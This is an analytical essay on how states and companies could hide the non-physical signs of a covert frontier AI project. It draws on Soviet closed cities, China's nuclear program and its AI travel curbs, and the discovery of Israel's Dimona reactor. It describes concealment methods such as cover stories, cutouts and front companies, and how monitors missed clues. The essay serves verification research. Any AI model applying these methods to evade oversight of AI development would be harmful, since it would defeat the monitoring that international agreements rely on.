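# Hiding the indirect signs of AI development: state programs, front companies and military-civil fusion

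## The signs of AI development and who watches for them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. A small number of companies do most of that work, much of it publicly. They advertise jobs, raise money, publish some of their research and sell the resulting systems. A government or company that wanted to build frontier AI secretly would have to hide two kinds of evidence. The first is the physical footprint of computing hardware, meaning the buildings, cooling equipment, power draw, heat and chip shipments that outsiders can observe. The second is indirect signs, meaning everything else that points to a project, such as hiring, money, publications, purchases of data and corporate records.

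Proposals for monitoring AI development focus mostly on hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for policing international limits on AI. Six call for satellite surveillance, but only two call for monitoring where AI researchers work, and only two for financial intelligence. So it is fairly unclear how far a determined state or firm could suppress the indirect signs, and whether that would be easier or harder than hiding a data center. Most of the available evidence is historical and comes from nine documented cases of concealment, from the Soviet Union's closed cities to the recent investigation of the company Megaspeed.

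### What the work needs, and what it leaves behind

*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* (Buchanan, 2020) gives the usual list of what AI development requires: data, algorithms and computing power. In practice, a project also needs skilled people and a lot of money.

Computing power comes from specialized chips, which frontier developers run by the thousand in data centers. Customs offices record the chips when they cross borders. The chips draw electricity and give off heat, which cooling equipment must remove. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) therefore treat satellite and infrared imaging, energy monitoring and customs records as three separate ways for a government to look for the same chips. Chips are also easy to count, and their number gives a rough idea of what their owner could build.

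AI development also takes many people, though they are harder to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the contributors named in developers' own technical papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists follow different rules and leave people out. OpenAI's appears to omit the Microsoft staff who supported the training infrastructure, and none of the three is likely to include the workers who built the data centers. A developer that published no names would still have to recruit these people, usually from other employers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry and colleagues, 2024) calls talent a poor indicator of AI capability because individuals are difficult to quantify and compare. An outsider can therefore infer from a burst of hiring that something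 is going on, but not how good it is.

Funding and spending on AI development show up in company accounts, investors' announcements, government budgets and published contracts. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that even a covert AI project might leave a substantial money trail because the work costs so much. They would look for it in purchases of chips, raw materials and data center components.

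Data and algorithms leave the least evidence. A developer may license text or images from a publisher, hire a contractor to label them, or run software that copies web pages and is recorded in the sites' access logs. But a dataset can also be handed over on a disk, without leaving such records. Outsiders learn about algorithms, the methods developers use to train and run their systems, mainly when someone chooses to disclose them in a paper, a patent or a released model. Sastry and colleagues expected in 2024 that frontier developers would share less about their methods. That makes it harder to tell why a developer has stopped publishing, since it could be a company protecting a trade secret or a state protecting a weapons project.

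### Who is watching

Export-control officials have the narrowest job. By 2025 the United States was restricting sales of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, according to Baker and colleagues, and these restrictions only work if officials find out who the final user is. Wasil and colleagues suggest the State Department's Blue Lantern program for arms exports as a model. Its officials can check a deal before granting the license, before the goods ship, and after they ship.

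Intelligence agencies have the wider job of warning their governments about what rivals are building. Journalists and independent researchers watch in order to publish what they find, and they have become good at it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organization Epoch AI has traced more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial satellite images to show new tunneling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site.

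The people who design agreements to limit AI mostly do no watching themselves, but their proposals depend on it. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, compare the problem to a prisoner's dilemma: two states might both prefer to hold back, but neither will if the other could continue undetected. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt work toward AI that far outperforms humans. It assumes that the parties will keep spying on one another out of self-interest, and its monitoring body would rely primarily on the intelligence they share. Scher and colleagues concede that secret efforts may still be hard to detect. Relying on national intelligence has a precedent in the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that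 inspects nuclear facilities. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

These watchers have access to different information. An open-source observer works only from information that is public or for sale. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *What is Intelligence?*, an official American primer, includes commercial databases in its definition of open-source intelligence. An intelligence agency can also use intercepted communications, human sources, and sensors that measure a site's physical signature. Financial intelligence only partly fits the standard list of disciplines. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes it as increasingly recognized as a separate practice that already covers odd billing and unusual purchases of computing power. Much of its data comes from confidential reports that banks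 file with governments.

| What the work needs | What an open-source observer can find | What an intelligence agency can add |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Satellite images, building permits, company statements, some sales records | Intercepted orders, electricity-grid data obtained by espionage |
| Skilled people | Job advertisements, author lists, professional profiles | Sources inside the project, intercepted messages |
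| Money | Company accounts, published budgets and contracts | Banks' reports of suspicious payments |
| Data | Announced licensing deals, public tenders | Private contracts and correspondence |
| Algorithms | Papers, patents, released models | Stolen documents and code |

There is some dispute about how useful the entries in the right-hand column are. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among six methods that could each, if fully developed, be enough to check compliance with an AI agreement, although they call its effectiveness unclear. They treat open-source information, satellite images, suppliers' records and financial audits only as supplements, because a determined violator could get around every one of them. But they add that getting around one method tends to expose the violator to another. For example, satellites would miss an underwater data center, but only a few companies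 know how to build one, and their employees might talk.

A scholar interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* argues that analysts should start with public information and then see how the secret material fits. Analysts used to start with the secret material and add a little public information.

Harack and colleagues think that spying and hacking can reveal important facts about a rival's data centers, but doubt that these methods can reliably and continuously account for every computation inside. An intelligence agency may therefore know that a data center exists and who owns it without knowing what it is used for.

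### What there is to hide, and how

That last situation shows that the word "secret" is too coarse. A program's existence, purpose and sponsor can be kept secret separately. A surprise party's existence is kept secret from the guest of honor, who does not know there is anything to find out. Someone who tours a house for sale "out of curiosity" while planning to buy it is hiding a purpose. An anonymous donor hides only the sponsor, since the charity has the money and knows what it is for.

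American officials call an operation clandestine if it conceals the action and covert if it conceals the actor, a distinction drawn in both Pasquale and Johnson's *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument* (2019) and the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018). Neither term quite fits a factory that has a known owner but makes something other than its stated product, so in the discussion of AI, "covert program" more broadly means a project whose existence, purpose or sponsor somebody deliberately hides.

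The secrets can also come out one at a time. Pasquale and Johnson discuss the 2011 American raid in Pakistan that killed Osama bin Laden. The attack on the compound could not have stayed secret for long, but they think the raiders could plausibly have left no trace of who sent them if one of the helicopters had not crashed there.

There are three general ways to keep such secrets, and most programs combine them.

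- The simplest is to withhold information, as an employee does who tells no one about a job offer until the contract is signed.
- A cover story is a false but plausible explanation for something that people can see. The same employee, leaving early for the interview, mentions the dentist.
- The work can also be spread over other organizations, so that no one outside sees enough of it to understand. A property developer who wants a whole street may have several agents each buy one house, and no seller learns that there is a plan.

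The developer's agents are cutouts, people or companies placed between the real buyer, employer or funder and the outside world. A front company is a business used as a cutout, which appears independent but acts for a hidden sponsor. Many cutouts are genuine firms with other customers. According to press accounts that Pasquale and Johnson repeat without vouching for them, the Central Intelligence Agency hired a private public-relations company, the Rendon Group, in the 1990s to run propaganda against Saddam Hussein from London. The company fed false stories to British journalists, who did not know their source. It also funded an Iraqi exile group that reportedly printed fake Iraqi newspapers, which put at least two organizations between the agency and the newspapers' readers.

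All of these methods have drawbacks. Withholding information works only as long as everyone involved keeps quiet, which gets harder with every person who joins. A cover story has to fit whatever else outsiders can check, including things its author did not think of. Spreading the work creates contracts, payments and shipping papers, and it brings in people who owe the sponsor no particular loyalty. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which joins civilian and military research, industry and procurement, poses a harder version of the problem because spreading the work is open national policy.

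### The claim about the physical footprint

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could tell whether anyone was breaking a ban on such research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that favors an international halt, and presented the paper at a workshop in the summer of 2026. The paper compares the search for secret AI projects with past searches for weapons of mass destruction and concludes that AI research looks harder to find. According to the paper, data centers and chips are "the only input with a notable physical footprint", and research needs relatively few chips.

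Progress in AI comes from computing power, algorithms and data. Of these, only computing power requires physical equipment that takes up space and gives off heat. A nuclear program, by contrast, has to handle uranium or plutonium in specialized plants. Research also takes less computing power than training a full-sized system, so there is less equipment to detect. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed the computing capacity of fewer than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Equipment on that scale would fit in an ordinary office, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find it.

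However, the same paper also argues that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a team that wants to advance the frontier has to test at scale, which takes more chips and raises the risk of detection. But Scher and Thiergart had already argued that a state could split its hardware into small clusters and hide each one, and that monitors should track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. The footprint may be less dependable than the paper's claim suggests.

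If the claim has a weak point, it is the word "physical". A team of several hundred people produces no unusual heat, but its salaries and its members' former colleagues, families and grievances could all expose it. Scher ranks whistleblowers and intelligence gathering as probably the most effective ways to find covert projects. Scher gives investigation using open sources a smaller role, expecting that it might catch those who break the rules without hiding, for example by publishing their results. That leaves open whether outsiders with no secret sources could find a project that was trying to stay hidden. The human signs could also fade. Both Scher and Baker and colleagues expect AI systems to take over a growing share of AI research, which could leave fewer people on a project who might leak.

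Part of this can be tested against the history of earlier programs. If they hid their people, money and purchases for decades and were exposed only by buildings and shipments, then a secret AI project with little hardware would be very hard to find. If payrolls, invoices and talkative insiders did much to expose them, the lack of a physical footprint would matter less than Scher's comparison suggests.

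Four questions make the cases comparable: what the sponsor hid (the program's existence, its purpose, who sponsored it, or some mixture), what leaked, who noticed (an intelligence agency or somebody working from public records), and how long it took them to notice. The public can learn of a program much later than an intelligence agency does, because the agency often has good reasons to say nothing, and years may pass between its discovery and the first newspaper story. Whatever questions are asked, the set of cases is biased because it includes only programs that somebody discovered.

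## Soviet and Chinese closed cities and numbered institutes

After 1945, the Soviet Union tried to hide the thousands of specialists in its nuclear weapons program by ordering them to keep quiet and moving them to places that outsiders could not visit. China did much the same from 1958. Both governments could decide where physicists worked, where their families lived and whom they could write to. No AI company has that much power over its staff, so these two programs probably come close to the most that anyone can do to hide people.

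### How a closed city worked

A closed city was a town that nobody could enter or leave without permission and that the state left off its maps. *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, Bukharin's 2004 article in the CIA's journal, counts ten that the Soviet Union built for nuclear weapons work, most of them in the Urals and Siberia. In unclassified documents, each city went by the name of a real town nearby plus a number. Ozersk, the site of the first Soviet plutonium plant, was Chelyabinsk-40. Secret institutes and factories in ordinary cities used post-box numbers in a similar way, so an employee could tell a neighbor the box number but not what went on there. From 1953 the whole complex belonged to the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, whose name did not refer to nuclear work.

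Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the closed cities took their isolation and coded language from the Gulag, the Soviet system of prison camps. Their builders also came from the Gulag, and late in 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working at Ozersk alone. The security service (later the KGB) worried more about these prisoners than about the scientists, because the prisoners would eventually leave. Its policy was to send only prisoners with at least three years left to serve. When the work was done, they finished their sentences in the remote camps at Vorkuta and were then sent to the far north or Central Asia. Some were first allowed to return to central Russia in 1955. Soldiers who had worked on the sites signed a promise to say nothing for 25 years.

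Permanent staff came in on the recommendation of someone already inside, followed by a background check. On arrival they signed an agreement that forbade them to reveal even the names of nearby rivers and lakes. They could make no personal phone calls to the outside, and censors read all their mail. At first they could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. By 1954 the director could let selected workers leave on vacation, but anyone who stayed received a bonus of half a month's salary. In 1957 staff in general gained permission to leave for one day at a time.

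The state compensated residents for this with better living conditions. Geographical, a British magazine, reports that Ozersk escaped the worst food shortages and had better housing and public services than the average Soviet town.

### Arzamas-16

The best-known closed city is Sarov, where the Soviet Union designed its first atomic bomb. After the war, Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, chose the laboratory site with the physicist Yuli Khariton and General Pavel Zernov. It was a small town with a disused monastery, about 400 kilometers from Moscow. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, Design Bureau No. 11, or KB-11, was founded there on April 13, 1946. Its first code name was Arzamas-60, after a city 60 kilometers away. This was soon changed to Arzamas-16, which revealed less about the location.

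About 10,000 prisoners built the laboratories and housing, and a 1947 decree assigned 1,400 guards to the site. A double fence enclosed 232 square kilometers. In a zone outside the fence, residents needed a permit, and outsiders could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms. Khariton, who ran the design work, later recalled that the security chief Lavrenti Beria's people "were everywhere".

Arzamas-16 became a city in 1954. *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city* (Rindzevičiūtė, 2025) describes a film about it that the nuclear ministry made for internal use in 1962–63. The film shows the cinema, the hospital and the schools but never mentions what the city produces. Three enterprises, including KB-11 and a bomb factory, employed the residents and paid directly for everything in town, so the cost of the schools was presumably kept in a secret budget too. The city, now called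 Sarov, has just under 100,000 inhabitants. KB-11's successor had about 20,000 employees in 2023, roughly one for every five residents. A state that wants to hide a laboratory of that size also has to hide the employees' families and the teachers and doctors who look after them.

Some of the first scientists later told interviewers that they had hoped to leave after the first bomb went off. Leading figures received apartments in Moscow that they could visit, but ordinary scientists and engineers did not. Later, the promise of a Moscow apartment and a permit to live in the capital helped attract young recruits. Some prominent scientists left Arzamas-16, despite its villas and full shops, to avoid losing the Moscow permits they already had.

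Soviet newspapers did not report on the city until November 1990, 44 years after its founding. By then the secrecy had harmed the scientists. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran plutonium purification at Ozersk, remembered handing over boxes of plutonium paste without knowing how much was inside, under rules that often put workers in danger. In *The materiality of secrets*, Siddiqi (2023) describes a "parasitic bureaucracy" of offices and paperwork that existed only because of the secrecy.

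The physicists also stopped publishing, which can itself be a sign of secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. After 1945, looking for the same sign in the Soviet Union was of little use, because everyone could already guess what its physicists were doing, and the lack of papers didn't show how far they had got.

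### What Western intelligence learned

The CIA's first nuclear analysts were mostly veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that they expected to follow Soviet progress mainly through published papers. By March 1948, according to the agency's own field reports, no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet Union.

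The information that leaked came largely from German and Austrian specialists whom the Soviet Union had taken in after the war. Most would clearly go home one day, so the security service kept them off weapons work, concentrated them where it could in places such as Sukhumi on the Black Sea, and made them wait two years before they left. Even so, Bukharin credits them with much of the West's early information about the program's sites, leading people and technical direction.

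The leaks began almost at once. In 1946 the German physicist Adolf Krebs traveled to the Soviet Union for a job interview with Nikolaus Riehl, whose team had made uranium metal in Nazi Germany. Krebs saw Riehl's new plant at Elektrostal, 40 miles east of Moscow, and discussed uranium production with him. Soviet officials then let Krebs go home, and he walked across the Berlin sector border and told Western intelligence what he had learned. Four more physicists returned from interviews and reached the West before Soviet security cracked down. Other returnees had seen less. Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* reproduces a report in which one of them describes a rumored nuclear plant at Chirchik, in Soviet Central Asia, only from the outside, as six long brick buildings behind an electrified fence thirty feet high.

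After the crackdown, Western intelligence intercepted the Germans' letters to their families. Censors had cut much of the text but left the return addresses. Analysts identified the members of Riehl's team by the Moscow post-office box they shared, and in October 1946 a letter from Riehl to his former secretary was postmarked Elektrostal. A box number revealed little in a single letter, but comparing several letters showed who belonged to the same group.

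The most telling evidence was commercial. In December 1946 an engineer at a chemical works near Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the works had begun making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. By mid-January it was shipping 30 tons a month, while the entire United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Only uranium production could use so much calcium of that purity. In mid-1947 a source at the works supplied shipping papers for three rail cars of calcium bound for Riehl's plant. Analysts calculated from the amount of calcium that the Soviet Union could be making as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

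None of this changed the CIA's forecast much. In October 1946 the agency expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable one. It repeated this estimate on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

On September 3 an American weather plane picked up evidence of the test. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, thinks that President Truman's announcement later that month probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who did not know that the United States could detect a test. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, argued that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months", but he was counting from the earliest date in its estimate rather than the one it had considered most probable.

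The analysts had trusted prewar geological surveys that showed little good uranium ore in the Soviet Union. The United States and Britain had taken control of the main foreign supplies and restricted equipment exports, and the analysts believed that these measures were working. A June 1947 report noted that the calcium pointed to two large reactors, but argued that the known ore could not support a project of that size and concluded that the program was going badly. Soviet miners were already digging poor but usable ore in the Urals. As further explanations, Steury notes that the analysts were scientists who may have been uneasy with evidence from spies, and that none of the roughly 80 estimates their office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

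I would not call this a success for Soviet secrecy.

The letters and shipping papers supported the correct conclusion, but the analysts discounted them because they were confident about a physical bottleneck. Someone who is sure today that export controls have left a country short of chips could discount reports of unusual hiring for the same reason.

Overhead photographs worked better, though they took longer. By 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified Sarov and every Soviet site that produced plutonium or enriched uranium, despite Soviet efforts to hide them. In November 1945 Kurchatov had asked Beria to move the plutonium plant to a lake, because cooling towers would give off telltale steam in winter, and the area had so many similar lakes that pilots could not use this one as a landmark. Bukharin doubts, however, that the CIA of the 1960s knew about the institutes and non-nuclear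 component factories in Moscow, Novosibirsk and other large cities. Ordinary buildings in open cities may have stayed hidden longer than the fenced towns did, and an AI laboratory looks much more like an ordinary building.

The photographs also showed little of what happened indoors. Enrichment plants make bomb material by raising the share of the uranium isotope that fissions easily. The older method, gaseous diffusion, uses enormous amounts of electricity, and centrifuges use far less. American analysts had reasonable estimates of how much power the diffusion plants drew, but not of how efficiently they used it, so their output estimates were very uncertain. In 1964 they judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely, but the Soviet Union had opened a pilot centrifuge plant in 1957 and had a full industrial plant running by 1964.

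One of the returning specialists, the Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe, had worked on the Soviet centrifuge and then patented the design in the West. Soviet managers regarded this as theft but said nothing, since a complaint would have revealed that they were using the machine. They kept the secret for more than 30 years and gave up any foreign patents of their own. Outsiders face a similar problem with data centers, because they can estimate the number of chips from the power draw but not how good the algorithms are.

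### China's factories and its missing physicists

China's program began with Soviet assistance and used similarly uninformative names. From 1958 the Second Ministry of Machine Building ran the nuclear industry, and its Ninth Bureau was responsible for weapons. The designers started in Beijing, and most later moved to Factory 221, on a high grassland in Qinghai province. The factory developed and built China's nuclear weapons for nearly twenty years. Factory 404, in the desert of Gansu province, made plutonium and shaped the uranium core of the first bomb. Both sites grew into towns, which had the cover names Qinghai Mining District and Gansu Mining District.

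The design organization became known as the Ninth Academy. It moved to Sichuan province and is now the China Academy of Engineering Physics, headquartered in Mianyang. It is still the only organization that develops China's warheads, and one of its institutes does the calculations for them in Beijing.

Several scientists in China's nuclear weapons program vanished from public life. Wang Ganchang was already known abroad for leading the discovery of a new particle at an international laboratory near Moscow. In 1961 he joined the program under the name Wang Jing, which he used for 17 years. Deng Jiaxian had earned his doctorate at Purdue University in Indiana in 1950. In 1958 he told his wife, Xu Luxi, that he was being transferred and could not say where. The Chinese press made his work public in 1986, shortly before he died at 62. Yu Min, who led the theoretical work on the hydrogen bomb,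 remained unknown to the public until 1988.

These men lost the years in which they might have made their names in open research, and Chinese universities lost them as teachers. Because they could not publish, the program also got no outside criticism of their work, although it is hard to say how much that mattered. China still tested an atomic bomb in 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later.

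American intelligence partly anticipated the first of these tests. Satellite photographs showed a test site at Lop Nur, and in a special estimate of August 26, 1964, analysts judged that it could be ready in about two months. But they thought a test before the end of the year was unlikely because China would not have enough bomb material. China exploded its bomb on October 16. The analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but the fallout showed enriched uranium. As in 1949, they had relied too heavily on their estimate of a scarce material.

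### Travel limits on Chinese AI researchers

It is tempting to say that AI researchers are harder to hide because they have public records and foreign colleagues. But so did many of the physicists. Khariton had taken his doctorate at Cambridge. The bigger difference is that he had no rival employer to go to, while a leading AI researcher can usually find another job, often in another country. China has begun to restrict that freedom in steps:

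- In March 2025 the authorities advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* gives the reasons as data leaks, technology theft and the poaching of staff. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* adds a fear that the United States might detain travelers and use them as leverage in negotiations. There was no formal ban.
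- Some AI engineers then had to report their plans for foreign trips, according to Tom's Hardware, but could still go.
- By May 2026 top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to go abroad, as anonymous sources told the reporters of Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026). The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes researchers handing their passports to their employers, a practice that began at DeepSeek.
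- On July 1, 2026 new rules on foreign investment took effect. They also restrict sending technical staff across borders, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes.
- On September 15, 2026 new border rules followed. Under these, ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) explains, the authorities can stop a citizen from leaving who has broken technology-export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security.
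- Later that month Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese account of that report, stresses that this is not a blanket ban and that nobody outside knows how many families it covers.

Most of these measures would have looked familiar in Arzamas-16 around 1954, when a director could approve a vacation. But China is trying to keep knowledge and people from leaving, rather than to hide that Alibaba and DeepSeek build AI, which is publicly known. The reported measures also leave researchers in ordinary cities, with phones and friends. That may be why news of the measures leaked so fast. Several people described the family rule to reporters soon after officials had begun to explain it, while the first Soviet newspaper article about Arzamas-16 took 44 years to appear.

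The limits could help an outside observer. Tom's Hardware reports that officials choose people by their importance to China's AI ambitions, not only by rank or employer. If a researcher who used to speak at foreign conferences stops coming, that is evidence that the state considers the work important, but it is weak evidence because people also skip conferences when they have a new baby or cannot get a visa.

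The controls may also make recruitment harder. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report, reports a concern that ambitious specialists will have to decide early in their careers whether to stay in China or leave. Sarov has a similar problem today. Rindzevičiūtė reports that Russia's state nuclear corporation cannot interest young Muscovites in moving there and looks for recruits at regional universities.

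To hide an AI team as thoroughly as the Soviet Union hid its bomb designers, a state would have to stop well-known researchers from publishing, changing jobs and answering messages, and their colleagues abroad would notice. It would do better to recruit people before they become known, for example from its defense universities. Yu Min, who had never studied abroad, had far fewer foreign colleagues to notice his disappearance than Wang Ganchang did.

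## Israel's Dimona reactor and its cover stories

Israel's nuclear weapons program was much more exposed from the start. American diplomats and aid officials regularly flew over the reactor site in the Negev desert, and Israel had to buy the main parts abroad. It could not keep everyone away, so it relied on cover stories to explain what people could see. The first ones worked until December 1960, when the United States worked out that the construction site near Dimona was a nuclear reactor. Israel then said the reactor was for peaceful research, and American scientists visited eight times without disproving it.

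### Buying a reactor in secret

In 1955 Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion asked Shimon Peres, the director general of the defense ministry, to find out how Israel could acquire the means to make nuclear explosives. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, use declassified American documents to reconstruct what followed. Peres wanted a foreign supplier that would sell Israel as complete a package as possible. France agreed in October 1957, and construction at Dimona began in early 1958.

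The reactor also needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and helps keep the nuclear reaction going. In February 1959, Norway agreed to sell Israel 20 tons. The water was surplus from an earlier Norwegian sale to Britain, so it went straight from Britain to Israel, although a Norwegian company was the seller on paper. Norway wanted to keep the sale quiet to protect its diplomatic standing and its business in the Middle East.

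Israel hid the project mainly from the United States, which opposed the spread of nuclear weapons and would probably have pressed France to cancel the deal or accept international inspections. An American aid program was also giving Israel a small research reactor at Soreq, near Tel Aviv, which started up at a public ceremony in June 1960. Anyone who heard that Israel was building a reactor could assume it was the one at Soreq.

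### How Washington found out

In late July 1960, an employee of American Machine and Foundry, the company that had installed the Soreq reactor, told diplomats at the US embassy that the French were building a 60-megawatt power reactor near Beersheba, the main town in the Negev. He had heard this from an Israeli oil executive and understood that the work had been going on for about two years. The embassy's message to Washington is the earliest declassified American document known to mention the Dimona project.

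Washington was slow to follow this up. On October 19 the State Department sent its embassies a list of questions from the CIA, marked routine. The American nuclear representative in Paris asked a member of the French Atomic Energy Commission, who flatly denied that the commission was helping Israel build a power reactor. This was literally true, because Dimona was not a power reactor. The National Security Archive's *Dimona Revealed* calls the denial a deliberate attempt to mislead, but Cohen and Burr think the official may not have known about such a closely held agreement.

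The most important witness was Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, who visited Israel by invitation in the fall of 1960 to advise its atomic energy commission on training. His hosts described the desert site as an agricultural experiment station. At the Technion, a technical university, he learned enough to conclude that Israel was training far more nuclear specialists than its declared projects needed. At the Weizmann Institute, a research center, someone upset his guide by mentioning that one laboratory expected to work with grams of plutonium. Gomberg told American officials in Paris what he suspected and gave a full account in Washington on December 1.

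Gomberg's evidence consisted mostly of indirect signs. No photograph of the desert could have shown how many specialists the Technion was training.

On December 2 the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, a group of nuclear analysts from several American agencies, reported that Israel was building a large reactor and a plant to separate plutonium. On December 8 a formal intelligence estimate concluded that making plutonium for weapons was at least one major purpose of the project. Secretary of State Christian Herter showed photographs of the site to the Israeli ambassador, who said he knew nothing about it. By December 19 the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* had published the story, partly because of leaks from John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. A few days later Ben-Gurion told the Israeli parliament that the reactor was exclusively for peaceful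 purposes. He also complained to the American ambassador that everybody in the United States was being told everything.

### The textile plant and the spy plane

The documents offer little support for either part of the familiar story that Israel disguised the reactor as a textile factory until American spy planes photographed it.

The story that the Dimona site was a textile factory came from Addy Cohen, an official at the Israeli treasury. In September 1960 he was showing development projects to the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, from a helicopter when a passenger asked about the big construction site. Cohen said it was a textile plant. In 2015, aged 87, he told Avner Cohen and William Burr that the question had caught him unprepared. He said the first thing that came to mind, because a relative of his wife's had designed a textile plant at Dimona.

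Records from the time complicate this account. Williams (1961), who had just left his post as deputy head of the embassy, lists the answers that Israeli officials had given to Americans in *A Catalog of Replies Regarding the Reactor*. According to this list, a finance official, probably Cohen again, had already given the textile answer on a flight in May 1960. An embassy telegram dates one such answer to February. Williams also quotes Cohen's explanation from December 1960: "that was our story at the time". Perhaps Cohen made up the answer on an earlier flight and then kept using it.

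It does not look like a coordinated cover story, however, because other Israelis gave different answers in the same weeks. In August and September 1960 a liaison officer told American attachés that the site was for metallurgical research, and once also mentioned meteorology. The American naval attaché had heard that there was a reactor southwest of Beersheba, although Dimona is to the southeast, so he found the nearest town to the southwest on his map and asked to visit the reactor there. The Israelis replied, truthfully, that this town had no reactor.

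Williams thought the first answer on the list was the most honest. In about October 1959, the head of the American aid mission, Jack Haggerty, asked an Israeli official about the site. The official said it was a military installation and told him to have his military attaché ask the Israeli army. Haggerty apparently forgot about it. Williams did not compare the answers until January 1961, after the secret was out. Each was believable enough on its own, but someone should have been suspicious when the same site was described as both a textile plant and a weather station.

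Dino Brugioni, who worked at the CIA's photographic center, recalled many years later that pictures taken by the U-2, the agency's high-altitude spy plane, in the first half of 1958 had shown digging near Beersheba. The center judged it a "probable" nuclear site. Its director showed the pictures to President Eisenhower and to Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and neither reacted. Cohen and Burr find the journalist Seymour Hersh's longer version of this story persuasive, but they want government records to back it up. The official inquiry into the reactor's late discovery does not mention the U-2, perhaps because the flights were too secret for a document of its classification.

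It took more than photographs to expose the reactor, whether or not Brugioni was right. If he was, the United States photographed the site almost as soon as the digging began, but the pictures made no visible difference for more than two years. Otherwise, the important photographs were those that British and American attachés took in the second half of 1960. Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb* dates two of the American ones to August and November, after the tip from the company employee.

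### Nearly three years in plain view

Construction had been visible for almost three years by December 1960. Fourteen months had passed since Haggerty asked about the site, and a little over four since the company employee's tip. American officials had also received other clues:

| Date | Clue | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1958 | U-2 photographs of digging, if Brugioni was right | Eisenhower and Strauss did not react |
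| April 1958 | The head of Israel's atomic energy commission mentioned plans for an "experimental" reactor | Analysts assumed that he meant Soreq |
| June 1959 | Norway told an American official about the heavy-water sale | The memo reached no senior official until December 1960 |
| Mid-1959 | A secret source reported on the site | Analysts dismissed the report because other parts of it were false |
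| October 1959 | An Israeli official called the site a military installation | Haggerty forgot |
| July 1960 | A company employee described a French-built reactor | Officials asked routine questions, then began to look harder |

The Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee's official *Postmortem* (1961) concluded that the agencies could have understood Israel's intentions at least a year earlier. It blamed the delay on poor communication and analysis rather than a lack of evidence. For example, the embassy's report of the April 1958 conversation was filed under general research, where someone looking for nuclear matters would probably have missed it. When the CIA learned of the heavy-water sale in 1960, it didn't know that the State Department already had a memo about it from the previous year.

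Some people doubted that bad filing alone explained the delay. John Hadden, who ran the CIA's Tel Aviv station in the 1960s, believed that officials sympathetic to Israel had held information back. Others thought that Eisenhower knew and chose not to interfere. Cohen and Burr report these suspicions but have no documents to prove them. They think the delay was very valuable to Israel, because early American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project.

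Spending on the reactor gave the United States almost no warning that it was being built. In late December 1960 the embassy put the cost at $17.8 million in foreign currency plus 29.2 million Israeli pounds. Herter had said $40 to $80 million, and Eisenhower $100 to $200 million. American officials suspected that Israel had diverted American government aid and tax-deductible donations from American charities to the project, so the American government may have unknowingly helped pay for it. When Herter asked the French foreign minister who had paid for the plant, the minister said he assumed the money came from the United States.

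### What the reactor was for

A reactor that runs on natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium, which stays mixed into the used fuel. To make a bomb with that plutonium, a country also needs a reprocessing plant, or separation plant, to dissolve the fuel and extract the plutonium. A research program has much less need for such a plant, so finding one at Dimona would have been strong evidence of a weapons program.

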